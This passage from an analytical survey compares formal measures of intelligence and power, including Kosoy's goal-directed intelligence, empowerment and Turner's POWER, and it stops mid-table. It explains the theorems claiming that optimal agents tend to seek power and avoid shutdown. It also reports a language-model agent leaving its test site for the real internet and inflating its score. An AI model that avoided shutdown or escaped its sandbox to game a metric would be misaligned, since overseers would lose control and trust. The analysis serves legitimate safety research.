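In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in those at or below 100 bits almost completely determines the score. The objection is clearly right about any single complex task, because an environment of 100 bits has a weight of about 10^(−30), and even perfect performance in it would not visibly change the score.

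Program length gives each complex environment little weight, but it is less clear that complex environments have little weight as a group. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight but can nearly double the number of environments, so their combined weight falls much more slowly. In Legg and Veness's sample, only about 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and a significant share had twenty or more. However, they had discarded programs that ran too long or never read the agent's actions, and the second rule probably removed many of the shortest programs.

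Legg and Hutter rely on *Occam's razor*, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject this appeal to simplicity. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently, and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They do accept simplicity as a way to compare how much computation algorithms require, and they cite a recent defence of Occam's razor in machine learning that does not assume the truth is simple.

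Kolmogorov complexity gives simplicity a precise meaning once someone has fixed a machine, though people can still disagree about which machine to use. It is harder to justify treating simpler environments as more probable. Any probability distribution over an infinite list must give tiny weights to all but finitely many items, so sufficiently complex environments must each be improbable. But this doesn't show that the simpler of two particular environments is more likely, let alone that each extra bit of program length should halve the probability.

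Legg and Hutter could treat the weights as setting how much each environment counts in a test, rather than how likely it is to occur. But they justify the weights by arguing that a rational agent uses Occam's razor, which Dominitz and Manski dispute.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asks whether behaviour alone can reveal that a system pursues a goal. Calling a policy goal-directed whenever it is optimal for some goal is useless, because every policy is optimal for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Kosoy's definition therefore penalises complex explanations.

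Let U be a utility function and ζ a prior, meaning beliefs about how the environment responds to actions. Let ζ₀ be the universal prior over environments. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are some U and ζ such that, for every policy π′,

if E[U | ζ, π′] ≥ E[U | ζ, π], then K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

The left side of the second inequality, K(π′), is the length of a program that achieves the goal at least as well as π. On the right, K(U) is the number of bits needed to state the goal, and the KL divergence D(ζ₀‖ζ) is a penalty for beliefs that differ from the universal prior. Suppose the goal takes 40 bits, the penalty is 60 bits, and the shortest program that does at least as well as π takes 500 bits. Then g is 500 − 40 − 60 = 400 bits. The policy's score is the largest g over all goals and beliefs.

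A goal can simply encode the policy by assigning 1 to each action π would take and 0 to any other. A few extra instructions turn this goal back into the policy by choosing the action with value 1, so K(U) can't be much smaller than K(π). The inequality applies to π′ = π, since π does as well as itself, so g can be only a few bits. A high score requires a goal that takes a much shorter program to state than to achieve.

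Kosoy intends the divergence to prevent the same trick with beliefs, but with its arguments in the order given, the penalty is too small. Take a policy that performs 1,000 actions picked in advance by coin flips. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 at the end for exactly this sequence and 0 for anything else, and let ζ give half its weight to that environment and half to ζ₀. Nothing is more than twice as probable under ζ₀ as under ζ, so the divergence is at most 1 bit. If utility equals the reward, the policy's expected utility is at least ½, and any policy that departs from the sequence has a lower expected utility. Every program that does as well must therefore contain the sequence, which takes about 1,000 bits, so a meaningless string of actions scores nearly 1,000 bits of intelligence. Using the length of the shortest description of ζ as the penalty, instead of the divergence,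 would fix this, because that description would also have to contain the sequence.

Program length also leaves out computing time. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every line of play is short, so g for the goal of winning at chess can't exceed that short length, even though the program would never finish in practice. Kosoy's first version of the definition therefore replaces K with a measure that adds running time, memory and the resources needed to construct the policy to program length, each with a chosen weight. The measure uses the logarithms of the times, so searching through all n-bit strings adds about as much as writing n bits into the program.

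Kosoy later noticed that the version with K alone is still well defined. The universal prior is uncomputable, so a policy optimal for it may have no program, in which case g is infinite.

### Optimization power over policies

Kosoy remarks that if we fix the goal and the prior, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and 2 to the minus complexity as the base measure. Suppose the shortest policy at least as good as π takes 500 bits and the others that good are much longer. The total weight of these policies is then about 2^(−500), so the optimization power is about 500 bits. If eight policies of 500 bits do as well, the optimization power is about 497 bits. Subtracting the fixed terms for the goal and the prior gives g.

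Subtracting K(U), the complexity of the goal, matters when comparing agents with different goals. Suppose a 300-bit planning program works equally well for any goal written into it. With a 40-bit goal the whole policy takes 340 bits, and with a 90-bit goal it takes 390. If no shorter programs do as well, the second agent scores 50 bits higher on raw optimization power, although both use the same planner. After subtracting K(U), both score 300 bits.

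Kosoy claims that g differs between universal machines only by a constant, whereas Legg-Hutter scores depend radically on the machine. The claim about g clearly holds for the two program lengths. The divergence needs a more careful argument, because changing the machine changes ζ₀ both inside the logarithm and in the average of that logarithm.

Even if the claim holds, much of the contrast comes from the scale. The 10 bits that took AIXI from near the top of Legg and Hutter's scale to near the bottom would change a program length by at most 10 bits, which hardly matters to a score of a million bits. But suppose, for illustration, that the constant is 200 bits. A policy that scores 11 bits on one machine, like the tidying robot under its default distribution, could score anywhere from −189 to 211 bits on another.

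Comparing two policies on the same machine doesn't remove the problem, because the constant only limits how much each score can change, and the two scores can change by different amounts. One policy could gain 200 bits from a change of machine while the other loses 200, so a lead of less than 400 bits might be reversed. Only an infinite score is unaffected by the choice of machine, and by Kosoy's account no computable policy has one.

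### Inferring goals from behaviour

Kosoy also makes two conjectures. The first is that chance rarely produces intelligence. If a random procedure picks the policy, the average g should be at most a fixed multiple of the procedure's complexity. The coin-flip example seems to contradict this as stated, since a very short program can flip 1,000 coins, or a million. The second conjecture is that a sufficiently intelligent agent has well-defined beliefs and goals, so if its intelligence is high under two different explanations, the best policy under one is also nearly the best under the other. Kosoy later wrote that the formal version of the second conjecture was probably false, but that another version might work.

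Kosoy presented the second conjecture as opposed to Armstrong's view that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann split a person's policy into a reward function R and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the planner to suit. The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair, but they prove that in any reasonable language three absurd pairs come within a small constant of the shortest possible description:

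- a planner that always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that greedily takes the best-paid action, with a reward for whatever the person in fact does;
- a planner that takes the worst-paid action, with the negative of that reward.

They also prove that reversing both the planner and the reward changes the complexity very little. A sensible account of someone's wishes is therefore about as simple as one on which the person wants the exact opposite and is extremely bad at getting it. They only conjecture that the sensible account is much more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this by pointing to how much detail human biases involve. They conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions* about what counts as rational or which rewards are plausible, and that no observation can supply these assumptions.

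Kosoy's inequality rules out all three absurd pairs. If every outcome is worth zero, the shortest program does as well as the person. A reward for whatever the person does takes as long a program to state as the policy itself. The person does as badly as possible under the negated reward, so any short program does at least as well. The inequality rules out these pairs because it assumes that an agent achieves its goal better than simple programs do, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

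That assumption suits competent agents much better than the irrational ones their paper is about. Someone may sincerely want to save money but keep failing, while a standing order to the bank, which takes very few bits to describe, would save more. This person's g for the goal of saving is close to zero or negative, so the measure would miss a goal the person really has.

A reader of Kosoy's proposal also objected that two different goals can share the same best policy, so even a true version of the second conjecture would not identify the goal. Kosoy answered that the aim was to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, which doesn't always require knowing it.

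## Empowerment

Empowerment measures what an agent could do from its present situation, whatever it wants, whereas the measures so far score what a system has done or what a particular policy would do. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later sense. They meant it to apply to any agent, and *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) repeats their examples of money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

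Empowerment requires no goal, default distribution, or weighting of actions, but someone still has to decide which results count as different.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose an agent picks an action A at random and its sensors then show a reading S. The *mutual information* between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A),

where H(S) is the entropy of the reading and H(S|A) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows the action. If two buttons each light their own lamp and the agent presses them equally often, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamps ignore the buttons, it is 0.

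Mutual information is also an average KL divergence. For each action, we take the divergence of its distribution of results from the agent's overall distribution of results, and then average over actions. Mutual information therefore depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that presses the left button 99% of the time gets only 0.08 bits, even though it could light either lamp at any time.

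Shannon faced the same problem with communication lines, whose quality shouldn't depend on what people happen to send. His solution was the *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information that any distribution over inputs can produce:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. For n-step empowerment, each sequence of n actions counts as one input, and the reading is taken after the last action. Most calculations fix the whole sequence in advance, so the agent can't react partway through. The distribution over action sequences that achieves the capacity is used only to score the agent's situation, and the agent need not act according to it.

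If every action has exactly one result, H(S|A) is zero, and the best distribution makes all reachable readings equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can reach.

### A grid with five actions

The first example, also from 2005, was an agent on a grid. At each step the agent can move north, east, south or west, or stay put. A move into a wall has no effect, and the agent senses its position. Away from walls, two steps can take it to 13 cells: its starting cell, 4 at distance one and 8 at distance two. Its two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. From a corner it can reach only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits. In a 10 × 10 maze with internal walls, Klyubin and colleagues found five-step values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 to 46 reachable cells.

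When the agent starts in the corner and takes a single step, three of its five actions leave it where it is, because one is to stay and two run into walls. If it chooses uniformly at random, it stays in the corner with probability 3/5 and reaches each neighbouring cell with probability 1/5, which gives 1.37 bits. Maximizing over action distributions makes the three outcomes equally likely, which gives the capacity of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

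The usual way to compute the capacity is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal weights on the actions and multiplies each weight by 2^d, where d is the divergence, in bits, of that action's results from the average results. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and repeats. In the corner, the three idle actions get a factor of 5/3 and the two real moves get a factor of 5. After rescaling, each idle action has a weight of 1/9 and each real move has 1/3, so all three cells are equally likely. One round is enough here, though noisy worlds usually take many.

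If the agent gets a second "stay" button, the mutual information in the corner under uniformly random choice falls from 1.37 to 1.25 bits, because the agent stays put more often. The capacity is still 1.58 bits. It also stays the same if we add a button that flips a coin and then does one of two things the agent could already do. Capacity therefore doesn't depend on how someone lists the actions. But in a world without randomness, the maximization always puts equal weight on each reachable reading, so the result depends on a count of readings instead of a count of actions.

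### Effective information

Unlike empowerment, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's *effective information* uses fixed weights. An experimenter sets a system to each of its possible states equally often, then computes the mutual information between the state chosen and the state that follows. Hoel argues that a coarse description of a system can score higher than a detailed one, and calls this *causal emergence*.

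In an example system with eight states, state 8 never changes, while each of the other seven leads to a random one of those seven. If an experimenter sets all eight equally often, the next state has an entropy of 3 bits. Knowing the starting state reduces this to 2.46 bits on average, so the effective information is 0.54 bits. Merging the seven random states leaves two states, neither of which ever changes. Setting those two equally often gives 1 bit of effective information, nearly twice as much. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) includes an example in which the coarse model also reaches 1 bit, a gain of 0.45 bits.

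The whole gain comes from a change of weights. Setting the two large states equally often means setting state 8 half the time instead of one time in eight. If the merged state keeps the total weight of its parts, the coarse description has weights of 7/8 and 1/8 and scores 0.54 bits, as before. The detailed description also scores 1 bit if the experimenter sets state 8 half the time.

The capacity is 1 bit at both levels. Merging states can never raise capacity, because any intervention on a merged state is an average of interventions on its parts, and merging the outcomes can only lose information. Hoel's procedure resets the base measure to equal weights after merging, the same step that made an untouched room seem to depart from chance.

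Critics have questioned the theory's dependence on uniform weights. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, reports the objection that no evidence favours them over other weights. It also reports the philosopher Joe Dewhurst's view that the theory offers better explanations, not new causal powers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that the gain disappears if the weights match how often the system is in each state. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) accepts this for the average but still finds gains for individual transitions and for other measures of causation.

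*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) concedes that the original theory needed uniform weights to detect emergence and that a good theory should not need them. It recommends uniform weights for its revised measure but does not require them. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later work also requires the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy. The merged state above would do badly on that test, since it leaves 2.8 bits of uncertainty about which of the seven states the system is in. The critics seem right about the original measure.

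### What the sensors record

Suppose the agent in the grid senses only its row. In the open, two steps can now produce five different readings instead of 13, so the agent's empowerment falls from 3.70 to 2.32 bits, although it can still reach the same cells.

Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of a grid. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, every cell had the same empowerment. When the agent could also sense the box's position, empowerment was higher near the box, because different routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. The agent's actions had the same effects as before, but it could now tell more of those effects apart.

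More detailed sensors don't always raise empowerment. If the sensors also show the result of a coin flip that the agent can't influence, H(S) and H(S|A) both rise by 1 bit, so empowerment stays the same. This is an advantage over optimization power with equal weights, where a more detailed record of failure is enough to raise the score. But any detail that the actions influence counts in full, however trivial.

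In the extreme case, the sensor also logs the agent's past actions. Each of the 25 two-action sequences then produces a different log entry, so two-step empowerment is log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits, in every cell. The value is the same in the corner, in the centre and in a cell with walls on all four sides, where an agent that senses only its position has zero empowerment. A duplicate "stay" button raises the score to 5.17 bits if the log shows which of the two buttons the agent pressed, because there are then 36 sequences.

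To an all-knowing and all-powerful agent, every situation looks the same, a problem Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods." A very long horizon has a similar effect. An agent that can reach every cell of a 10 × 10 maze within its horizon scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it starts. Empowerment can therefore distinguish one place from another only if the agent's sensors and actions are limited, and Salge and colleagues left open how to choose those limits.

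An agent's empowerment depends on the frame in which someone describes it, even when the sensor reading is the complete state of the world. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that, in a deterministic world, empowerment computed from sensor readings matches empowerment computed from the world's state only if the sensor never merges end states that the agent would use. The complete state is not a neutral standard, however. In a reversible world, different states never merge, so every choice leaves a trace somewhere, if only in the heat of a motor. A sensor that recorded everything, including the agent, would therefore amount to a log of the agent's actions.

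### Continuous actions

Counting readings no longer works when actions are continuous. Suppose an agent pushes a cart and then reads its position exactly. Every different push gives a different reading, so the agent could encode any amount of information in the decimal places of a single push, which makes the capacity infinite. Noisy readings don't make it finite if the pushes can be arbitrarily strong, because the agent could space them far enough apart to distinguish them despite the noise.

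The capacity becomes finite with both noise and a limit on effort. Let the reading be g·a plus bell-curve noise of variance N, where a is the force and g is how far the cart moves per unit of force. If the average of a² can be at most P, then

C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/N).

The fraction is the ratio of signal to noise, and a ratio of 15 gives 2 bits.

Both limits affect which situations look empowered. Suppose a robot can move a cart in one direction with g = 10 on a rail, or in two directions with g = 2 in each on an open floor. If P/N is 1, the rail gives 3.33 bits and the floor 1.58. If P/N is 1,000, the rail gives 8.30 bits and the floor 10.97. The rail ranks higher until the ratio reaches 24, so assuming finer sensors can reverse the ranking.

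If the noise describes a real sensor, changing units doesn't change the capacity, because signal and noise change together. But modellers also add noise to keep the capacity finite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this, and also uses a limit on power and a matrix that selects which parts of the state an agent senses. If the modeller always sets the noise to one unit, switching to a smaller unit of length raises the capacity. Effort also has units, so for a robot with a wheel and a sliding arm, the modeller has to decide how much torque counts as the same effort as a given force.

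*C-STEP* (2026) tries to remove the noise from the comparison. When the noise is small, the capacity is roughly the largest differential entropy the agent can give its next state, minus a term that depends only on the width of the noise. That term is the same in every situation, so *C-STEP* drops it and compares situations by that entropy alone.

However, differential entropy depends on the variables used to describe the outcomes. For example, one machine might be able to make any cube with a side from 0 to 0.5, and another any cube with a side from 0.6 to 1. The first has the wider range of side lengths (0.5 against 0.4), but the second has the wider range of volumes (0.78 against 0.125). Without noise to define which cubes are distinguishable, the choice of variable determines which machine has more options.

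### Plasticity

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) reverses the channel, defining an agent's *plasticity* as how much its observations can influence its later actions. Because an agent and its environment keep responding to each other, the paper uses a variant of *directed information*, which measures how much one sequence helps predict the next item in another, beyond what the second sequence's own past reveals.

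In this framework, an agent maps histories to actions and an environment maps histories to observations. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns one into the other, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. For example, in a poker game between Alice and Bob, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment.

Abel and colleagues also prove that empowerment and plasticity trade off. Over any given interval, an agent's empowerment and plasticity add up to at most the interval's length times the logarithm of the number of possible actions or observations, whichever is smaller. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the light changes at random and the mouse can only react to it, while at the other end the lever controls the light completely. The work is purely theoretical. Describing both actions and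 observations more finely raises the limit.

The trade-off concerns a particular agent, so empowerment here depends on that agent's own action probabilities and is not maximized over action distributions. If an agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances, its past observations determine its next action, so the action adds no information. A chess program that always plays the move it calculates to be best therefore has zero empowerment in this sense, even if it wins easily.

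### Language model agents

Maximizing over all possible action distributions is impractical for large systems, so recent experiments mostly measure *effective empowerment*, the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use it to measure the general ability of language models that browse websites or use software tools. They measure how much information an agent's action gives about the state a random number of steps later, beyond what the present state gives.

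Empowerment is hard to compute from text because different strings can describe the same state, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". Counting every string as a separate state gives poor estimates. Song and colleagues train a network to represent texts as points in a space and to recognise which later observations go with which actions. In a grid game with paraphrased descriptions, this method had a typical error of 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for direct counting. The learned representation is in effect the sensor, since it determines which texts count as the same reading.

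Effective empowerment correlated with task performance in many of the tests. When agents received no instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and their rewards fell too. The agents tested on WebArena, a test of web browsing, used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and a Qwen model. The rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 for three of the four kinds of website, but there was no clear relationship for shopping. Pooled over all four, the correlation was only 0.39, though still higher than for simple measures of how varied the agent's behaviour was.

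Two of the failures resemble the action log. In 40% of its runs on the Reddit tasks, the Qwen model left the test site for the real internet, where it inflated its score by reaching many different pages unrelated to the task. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. Each message reflected the command that caused it, so the estimate counted the errors as influence.

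Results were more promising for access to restricted systems. Song and colleagues set up an administration site where the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could work. Over 182 runs with GPT-4o, the estimate averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. The true quantity can't be negative, so the negative average shows that the estimation error is a substantial fraction of the effect.

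These scores depend on which actions the agent tends to choose, which depends partly on the mix of goals in its prompts and how much randomness it uses to pick its words. An agent that always did the same thing in a given state would score close to zero even if it was extremely capable. The original maximization would avoid this problem, but it is currently infeasible for such agents.

### Assistants that empower people

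An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment doesn't need to know what the person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies this idea to assistants that suggest code. A programmer's choice carries little information when it is predictable, so the assistant is trained to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. A language model estimates the probability of each continuation, and the training example is the longest one that stays above a threshold.

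Assistants trained this way led to more correct programs than every alternative tested on 554 problems, with another language model simulating the programmer. Ellis and colleagues then ran a blind study in which 18 people used both a trained assistant and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. Afterward, 78% of participants said they would rather use the trained assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333.

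The results are encouraging for such a simple method, but its connection to empowerment is loose. It uses the language model's probabilities in place of the programmer's action distribution, and it measures only the entropy of the next action, which is an upper limit on that action's influence. A choice between two variable names counts as much as a choice between two algorithms if both are equally hard for the model to predict. The minimum probability for a continuation was also a choice, set at about 80% in the simulations and 1 in 16 in the study with people.

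Empowering one person can take options away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would be if the assistant acted at random. The bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities. In one case, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stopped on top of it. The random assistant's behavior is itself a default distribution, and it moves boxes too, so a comparison with an assistant that does nothing might give different rates.

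Even with only one person, the assistant may provide the wrong kind of influence. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four goals, seven useless switches and three time steps. If the assistant enables the switches, the person can flip any one of them or none at each step, which gives 8³ possible histories, or 9 bits. If the assistant helps with the goals, the person can reach any one of the four at any of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore enables the switches, and the person reaches none of the goals.

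Each sensor reading here is a whole history of the world's state. If it recorded only which goal the person had reached by the end, the switches would give the person 0 bits of empowerment, and help with the goals would give log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The assistant would then do the right thing, but only because someone had built the person's possible goals into the sensor.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, put the goals into the measure openly. They list goals a person might have, estimate the probability that the person would attain each one if they pursued it, and take

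log₂ Σ (probability of attaining the goal)^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable success at a few goals counts for more than a slight chance at many. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of four goals has 2 bits of power. The measure resembles POWER, which averages an agent's ability across reward functions. Unlike empowerment, it also takes account of human error. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would offer as many options as possible, whereas one that maximizes this measure stops when a longer menu would cause too many mistakes.

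The two measures can disagree even when every outcome is a possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this kind, each with 50 states. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with this goal-based power (with ζ = 1). The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The list of goals now affects measured power as the sensor did before. If one of the four goals is "a tidy room" and someone replaces it with five goals for five tidy arrangements, all equally attainable, the person's power rises from 2 to 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham list the choice of goals and the level of detail in the world model among the risks, since a convenient but inaccurate choice of either could make an assistant look more empowering than it is.

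## POWER: average ability across reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) introduced *POWER*, which depends on how well an agent could achieve a goal, averaged over many possible goals. The paper spells it in capitals to distinguish it from everyday power. Money gives people power because it helps with many goals, and someone in handcuffs has little because the handcuffs make most goals harder to reach. Empowerment depends instead on how many results an agent can bring about, whether or not any goal calls for them.

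POWER was part of an attempt to make the instrumental convergence thesis precise. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell expect highly intelligent AI agents to seek power because it is useful for so many goals, while sceptics suspect that this attributes human instincts to machines. Turner and colleagues prove theorems about which actions are optimal for most goals, so their conclusions depend on what "most" means.

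### The definition

The setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving between them. A reward function R gives every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is there. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the future matters, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now. The optimal value V*_R(s, γ) is the largest expected total that any policy can collect from state s. If D is a probability distribution over reward functions, then

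POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does. The later steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

The base measure is D, which weights goals instead of outcomes. A common choice gives each state an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. In the paper's main example, an agent stands at a fork with three exits, which lead to states like these:

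| State | What the agent can do there | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | stay forever | 1/2 |
| Left | stay, or visit a neighbour that sends it straight back | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) |
| Right | stay, or move to a neighbour and stay there | 2/3 |

In the dead end, POWER depends on only one reward, which averages 1/2. On the right, the agent settles in whichever of the two states has the higher reward, and the higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3. The left state falls in between because the agent can collect the neighbouring state's reward only every other step. With γ close to 1, the left state's POWER is 7/12. If the agent can settle in any of n states, POWER is n/(n + 1).

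### Dependence on the distribution

These values hold only for that distribution. Turner and colleagues write that "POWER is sensitive to choice of distribution" and give an extreme example. If D always gives a reward of 1 to the dead end and 0 to every other state, the dead end has the highest POWER possible, because an agent rewarded only for being there needs no other options.

Treating all states alike rules out that example but doesn't determine every ranking. Suppose one state offers a guaranteed choice between two lasting outcomes. Another sends the agent into a dead end half the time and to a choice of four lasting outcomes the other half. For a patient agent with uniform rewards, the first state has a POWER of 0.67 and the second 0.65. If each outcome instead independently has a reward of 1 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise, the first state's POWER is 0.020 and the second's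 is 0.025, so the ranking reverses. Having more options is worth some risk when good outcomes are rare, but not when most outcomes are fairly good.

Averaging over reward functions also requires a common scale for them, although the scale of any one agent's utilities is arbitrary. Suppose states A and B are dead ends, and half of all agents want to be in A while half want to be in B. If each agent gets a reward of 1 for being in the state it wants, A and B both have a POWER of ½. If the reward for agents who want B is changed to 10, their preferences stay the same, but B's POWER rises to 5.

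### Counting permutations

Instead of defending one distribution, Turner and colleagues consider every way of rearranging it among the states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the method with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In their simplified version the player can either die at once or survive and finish with a cherry or an apple. The method has four steps:

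1. Start with any rewards, such as 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple.
2. Rearrange these numbers among the three endings in every possible way. The six results form the *orbit* of the original reward function.
3. Count how many of them favour each option. Death is best in two, and survival is best in four.
4. Call the majority a tendency. Here, optimal agents tend to survive.

Whatever reward numbers we start with, at least as many arrangements of them favour survival as favour death. Whenever death has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the cherry's makes survival best, and the swap never turns two different arrangements into the same one.

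The same procedure works for a distribution over reward functions. Turner and colleagues say that B beats A for "most" distributions if every distribution has at least as many rearrangements that favour B as favour A. The distribution that gave the dead end maximal POWER is then only one of many in its orbit, which also contains a similar distribution for each of the other states.

This removes the choice of a starting distribution but gives every rearrangement equal weight. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that it has "endowed each orbit with the counting measure" and that people may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others. It also notes that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than pick one at random from an orbit.

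### The main theorem and the stronger bound

The main theorem concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. Only the long-run share of time such an agent spends in each state matters. Let A and B be two sets of possible patterns of these shares. B contains a *copy* of A if swapping pairs of states turns every pattern in A into one in B. Suppose B contains a copy of A, and the other patterns that could be uniquely best share no states with those in A or B. Then B is at least as likely as A to contain an optimal pattern, for most distributions in the sense just defined.

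Shutdown is the most important application. Suppose it is a single terminal state, and the agent could instead settle permanently in some other state. Swapping the two states then provides the copy, so optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues also prove versions of the result for every discount rate, but these require the environment to have much stricter symmetries.

The original theorem guarantees only that at least half of each orbit favours B or is indifferent. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this share is at least n/(n + 1) if B contains n suitable copies of A. At the fork with three exits, the agent can settle in the dead end, in one state on the left or in either of two on the right. The dead end can be swapped with any of the other three, so avoiding it is optimal for at least three quarters of every reward function's orbit. With independent uniform rewards, avoiding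 it is optimal about 76% of the time, slightly above the bound because the agent can also alternate between the two states on the left.

An action that leads to more POWER need not be optimal for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3, but the second move is optimal with probability 2/3, because passing through the more powerful state is usually a detour. A simpler example is a waiting room with four one-way exits, each leading to a dead end. A patient agent has a POWER of 5/6 in the room and 1/2 beyond any exit, yet staying in the room forever is optimal for only one reward function in five, because for the rest at least one dead end has a higher reward than the room.

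### Splitting the shutdown state

The result of counting permutations depends on what we treat as one state. Suppose a robot can either shut down, which is one terminal state, or survive in one of two others. If no rewards tie, each of the three states is equally likely to have the highest reward across permutations, so survival is optimal with probability 2/3.

Now suppose a more detailed model also records whether the robot shuts down on the left, in the middle or on the right of its dock, and the robot can choose the spot. Three of the five terminal states are then shutdown states, so shutdown is optimal with probability 3/5. The robot could always choose its spot, so the change is in the model alone. Turner and Tadepalli only conjecture that ratios such as 3 to 2 hold for general distributions, but for a reward function with no ties we can count the 120 permutations, of which 72 favour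 shutdown.

The result is different if chance picks the spot:

| How the model describes shutdown | Shutdown optimal | Survival optimal |
|---|---|---|
| one state | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| three states, robot selects | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| three states, chance selects (uniform rewards) | 5/18, or 28% | 72% |
| three states with one shared reward | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If the robot chooses where to shut down, it gets the best of three rewards, so each added spot is another chance for shutdown to offer the highest reward. If the spot is chosen at random, shutdown is worth the average of the three. An average of several draws is less likely than a single draw to be very high, and the robot prefers shutdown only if that average beats the better of the two survival rewards.

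That 28% depends on the distribution over rewards. If one of the five states has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, shutdown is better in three of the five arrangements. These are the ones where the rewarded state is a shutdown state, so shutdown has an expected reward of ⅓ and both ways to survive have reward 0. If instead one state has reward 0 and the rest have reward 1, survival is better in three of the five arrangements and the other two are ties. The theorem doesn't apply here because swapping states can't turn a lottery over three states into a single certain outcome.

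In the last row, no goal depends on the spot, and the answer is the same as the original. This approach is the same as dividing a split outcome's weight among its parts. To use it, someone has to decide which differences goals can depend on.

A defender of the theorem can reply that a more detailed model would split survival too. If the robot can also select among three versions of each surviving state, survival has six states and shutdown has three, so the probability is 2/3 again. An active robot can usually affect more details of the world than an inactive one, so in most realistic models survival would gain more states than shutdown. This seems right as a rule of thumb, but it is an argument about which models of the world are reasonable, and it doesn't follow from counting permutations.

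### Histories instead of states

Turner later applied the same counting to goals that depend on whole histories. His example is an agent that flips pixels in a webcam image and can lose all control over them with its first move. The same pattern appears in a smaller device that can either switch itself off permanently or stay on at the first step. At each of the next nine steps, it presses a red or a green button. Its lamp shows that colour if the device is on and otherwise stays dark.

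| What the goal depends on | Possibilities after switching off | Possibilities after staying on | Share of orbit favouring staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lamp's final state | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
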